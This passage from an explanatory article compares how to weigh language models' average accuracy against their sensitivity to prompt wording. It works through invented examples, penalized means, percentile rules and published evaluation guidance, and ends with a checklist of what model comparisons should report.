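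In an invented example, model A has a mean accuracy of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.06 across a large pool of reasonable prompts, while model B has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If the team has to use one prompt without testing it, B is the better choice. Its expected accuracy is one percentage point higher, and it almost never falls below 0.70, whereas A does with about 16% of prompts if the accuracies follow a bell curve.

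Now suppose the team tries three random prompts on each model, measures their accuracies exactly and keeps the best. For a bell curve,

> expected highest of three = mean + 0.846 × standard deviation

This gives 0.811 for A and 0.778 for B, so A, the less accurate and less stable model, is now ahead by more than 3 points. With ten prompts, the figures are 0.852 for A and 0.785 for B.

Real tests contain errors, so the team will sometimes pick the wrong prompt. If e is the standard error of each measured accuracy, and the errors are independent, the expected true accuracy of the chosen prompt is

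> mean + 0.846 × s² / √(s² + e²)

With 100 questions per prompt, e is about 0.043. The chosen prompt then has an expected accuracy of about 0.801 for A and 0.772 for B, so A keeps most of its advantage. B gains almost nothing from the search because its prompts are nearly equal in accuracy and the differences in their test scores are mostly due to chance.

A has an advantage only if the standard deviation of 0.06 reflects real differences between prompts rather than chance. Errica and colleagues write that a highly sensitive model may need a lot of prompt optimization, while a less sensitive one may have no further room for improvement.

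### Who controls the prompt

The same three prompts can produce different expected results from the same model, depending on how someone chooses among them:

| How the prompt is chosen | Expected accuracy | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tests all three and keeps the best | mean + 0.846 × s | −0.846 |
| One of the three at random | mean | 0 |
| The worst of the three | mean − 0.846 × s | 0.846 |

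All three are penalized means with different values of λ. Before setting λ, a team needs to know who controls the prompt and whether that person can test it first. If the team controls the prompt and can test it, variation is useful and λ should be negative. If prompts arrive roughly at random, variation has no effect on the average. A positive λ makes sense when the team expects prompts that work poorly or needs to protect itself against them.

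#### A fixed pipeline

The best-strategy rule applies to a company that sorts incoming invoices with one prompt that only its developers can edit. The company would choose model A after testing a few prompts.

A team that controls its prompts can also use a different one for each kind of task. With the best strategy for each of Manik and Wang's four benchmarks, the 26B-A4B model would score 0.783 and E4B 0.775. This narrows the gap from 1.8 points to less than one, because E4B's best strategy varies more from task to task. Choosing the best model as well as the best strategy for each benchmark would raise the score to 0.796, but keeping the three models this requires loaded would take about 78 GB of memory. These scores are slightly too high, because the same questions are used both to choose the strategies and models and to score them.

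The advantage lasts only if the company keeps control of the prompt. If a developer edits the prompt or a new version of the model replaces the old one, and nobody repeats the test, the prompt becomes closer to a random draw. With average accuracies of 0.76 for A and 0.77 for B, A is still the better choice if a tested prompt is in use for more than about a quarter of the year. The cost of repeating the tests also counts against A.

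#### An open chat product

In a chat product, the developer usually writes some standing instructions, but users write the rest, and nobody tests their wording first. The weighted mean, with weights taken from a sample of real requests, is therefore the natural starting point for comparing models.

Stability doesn't matter to a developer who cares only about the total number of right answers, because it doesn't raise the mean. It does affect how those answers are distributed among users. A user who always writes in a style that suits the model badly will keep getting poor answers. A prompt two standard deviations below the mean has an accuracy of 0.64 with model A and 0.75 with model B. A developer who wants the product to work for nearly everyone should look at a low percentile of accuracy as well as the mean.

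Nalbandyan and colleagues found that two models with similar highest scores can differ in stability. They varied the prompt, the order of the options and the random seed on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. Yi-1.5 34B's accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 71.1%, while Llama-3 70B's ranged from 68.8% to 72.4%. These ranges combine three kinds of change, so they overstate the effect of the prompt alone. A chat developer would still have good reason to prefer Llama, since users vary in more than their choice of prompt.

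The developer should also count flips on reworded requests, because accuracy scores can hide them. Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can be sensitive to wording too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes Princeton researchers' tests of 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts but could fail when someone reworded an instruction.

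#### A high-stakes use

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If doctors write their own prompts, the hospital should compare low percentiles of each model's accuracy across prompts. The 5th percentile is 0.661 for model A and 0.754 for model B, so B is safer.

The answer changes if the hospital tests three prompts and keeps using the best one. A single untested prompt has a 16% chance of leaving model A below 0.70, but the best of three has only a 0.4% chance (0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16), assuming exact measurement. High stakes alone therefore don't require the hospital to choose the stable model, but the hospital does need to confirm the result on held-out cases and prevent untested edits to the prompt.

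Accuracy may also be the wrong quantity to compare, because it counts every error equally. Imagine that one configuration makes 60 false alarms and misses 10 dangerous combinations in 1,000 checks, while another makes 20 false alarms and misses 30. The second is more accurate, at 95% against 93%. But if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is

> first: 60 + 20 × 10 = 260
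>
> second: 20 + 20 × 30 = 620

The hospital can use expected harm in place of accuracy in any of the five rules, with the signs reversed. Whether a person reviews the output also matters. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough for a tool that assists people but too low for one that acts alone.

For some risks, the relevant number is a model's highest accuracy across prompts. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack should assume that the attacker will search for a prompt that works, so a low average doesn't show that the model is safe. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its draft guidelines on benchmark tests that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

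### Arguments for preferring stable models

Errica and colleagues recommend models with low sensitivity and high consistency for production systems, where developers have to test and replace models quickly. This matters most for programs that call a model several times in a row. If small prompt edits change 5% of the answers at each of five steps, and the changes are independent, about 23% of runs will contain at least one changed answer (1 − 0.95⁵). Finding the step responsible takes time even if the final results are no worse on average.

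Chatterjee and colleagues share this preference for the sake of users, provided the models are about equally accurate. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that, at similar accuracy, a model that repeats the same mistakes is arguably better than one whose mistakes change. The Princeton researchers give a reason, although they are discussing repeated runs rather than different prompts. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, a team can avoid giving it those tasks, which isn't possible when the failures change from run to run.

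These arguments mostly assume that accuracy is about equal. They say little about how much accuracy a team should give up for stability.

### Objections

#### A stable model can be wrong every time

Qwen-2 7B was the smallest model Nalbandyan and colleagues tested and had low accuracy on both of their multiple-choice datasets. Yet it was the most consistent when they repeated a fixed prompt with different random seeds, and 95.8% of its pairs of answers matched on AGIEval. That test varied only the seed, but a model can also repeat its mistakes when the prompt changes.

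Stable errors are also harder to notice. For example, two models might each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first gets the same 20 questions in every 100 wrong under any prompt, while the second has an independent 20% chance of error each time it is prompted. A program asks every question with three different prompts and passes any disagreement to a person. This check misses all of the first model's errors. The second model gives the same wrong answer three times on only 0.8% of questions, although a person has to check 48% of the questions.

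Real models fall between these extremes. The Princeton argument supports choosing the first model if the team can predict which questions it will miss. Otherwise, the second may be safer, provided the team has the resources for the checks. Either way, the team should set a minimum accuracy before it compares stability.

#### The value of λ is arbitrary

No experiment can determine the right λ, because it depends on the team's preference. A team can make the choice less arbitrary by deciding which percentile of accuracy it cares about, then using the matching λ. If accuracies follow a bell curve, λ = 1 gives roughly the 16th percentile, 1.28 the 10th and 1.645 the 5th.

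It can also calculate the λ at which two models tie:

> break-even λ = difference in means / difference in standard deviations

For the earlier pair, with means of 80% and 78% and standard deviations of 8 and 2 points, this is 2/6, or 0.33. Anyone willing to give up more than a third of a point of accuracy to remove one point of standard deviation should choose the second model. For the two Gemma models, no positive λ is needed to favor E4B, because it is both more accurate and more stable.

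A more serious fault of the penalized mean is that its standard deviation term treats unusually good results as instability. Suppose a model scores 75% with all three prompts, and an improved version scores 75%, 75% and 85%. The mean rises to 78.3, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 4.7, so with λ = 1 the penalized score falls from 75 to 73.6. The mean, the worst case and the percentiles are safer for a final decision because they can't fall when a model improves on one prompt and stays the same on the others.

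#### The result depends on the prompts

If Manik and Wang had left out few-shot CoT, the mean would have been 0.750 for the 26B-A4B model and 0.746 for E4B. The larger model would then have had both the higher mean and the higher best-strategy score, even though neither model had changed.

Errica and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a sensitivity score depends on the use and on which prompts the evaluator varies. It is best to choose the prompts before seeing any results, and to draw them from requests the product will receive. A team without such requests can repeat the comparison, leaving out a different strategy each time. If leaving one out changes which model wins, as it does here, the team needs to judge how common that strategy will be.

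### What a model comparison should report

Official guidance on these choices is recent and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, including staff at companies that deploy them, but NIST also sought comments from procurement specialists and others who read evaluation reports.

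According to the Princeton researchers' comment to NIST, the draft recognizes that changes in prompt format may cause variation that the statistical analysis doesn't account for. The researchers want evaluators to measure that variation by rewording prompts, and to report it along with worst-case results and how much each task's outcome varies between runs. In their own tests, which used five runs per task, reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

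In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper recommends matching the statistic to the purpose, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It allows evaluators either to give every model the same prompt or to look for a prompt that suits each model in order to find out what it can do. In both cases, the scoring should be the same for all models.

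The second approach is fair only if the evaluator tries a similar number of prompts on each model. With model A from the earlier example, the best of three prompts averages 0.811 and the best of ten averages 0.852. A company that tries ten prompts on its own model and three on a competitor's could therefore report a 4-point lead even if the models were identical. A report should state how many prompts the evaluator tried on each model.

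The network also advises evaluators to tune prompts on different questions from those used for the final results. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, but calls this split a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. With 500 labelled questions, the test would have 100 to 150, giving a standard error of about 4 points at 75% accuracy. That's too imprecise to separate models like the two Gemmas, so a team comparing close competitors should probably reserve a larger share for the test.

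Its list of things to record includes the model version, provider, prompt templates, settings, and full logs of inputs and outputs. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. Those discarded results would be useful because readers who see only the winning prompt's result can apply only the best-strategy rule. But tuned prompts aren't a random sample of what users write, so their average can't replace a test on realistic prompts.

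The guidance doesn't explain how to trade accuracy against stability, and the network leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope. A reader can apply any of the rules above if the comparison includes the following:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of every model with every prompt, including rejected prompts | To calculate the best, mean, weighted mean and worst case |
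| Several templates for each strategy | To estimate percentiles and separate strategy from wording |
| The answer and mark for each question and prompt | To count flips, gains and losses, and to run paired tests |
| Exact prompts, model version, provider, reasoning effort and other settings | To judge whether the test resembles the reader's own use |
| The answer extraction rule and the share of unreadable replies | To separate wrong answers from formatting failures |
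| How many prompts the evaluator tried for each model, and on which questions | To judge how much the best score owes to the search |
| Number of questions, repeated runs and error bars | To judge which differences could be chance |
| Time, memory and cost per answer | To choose between models with similar scores |

Accuracies alone are enough for a first comparison, though counting flips requires each model's individual answers. Manik and Wang's table lists the accuracy for each combination of model, benchmark and strategy, so a reader can replace the paper's weights, drop a benchmark or assume a different mix of users.
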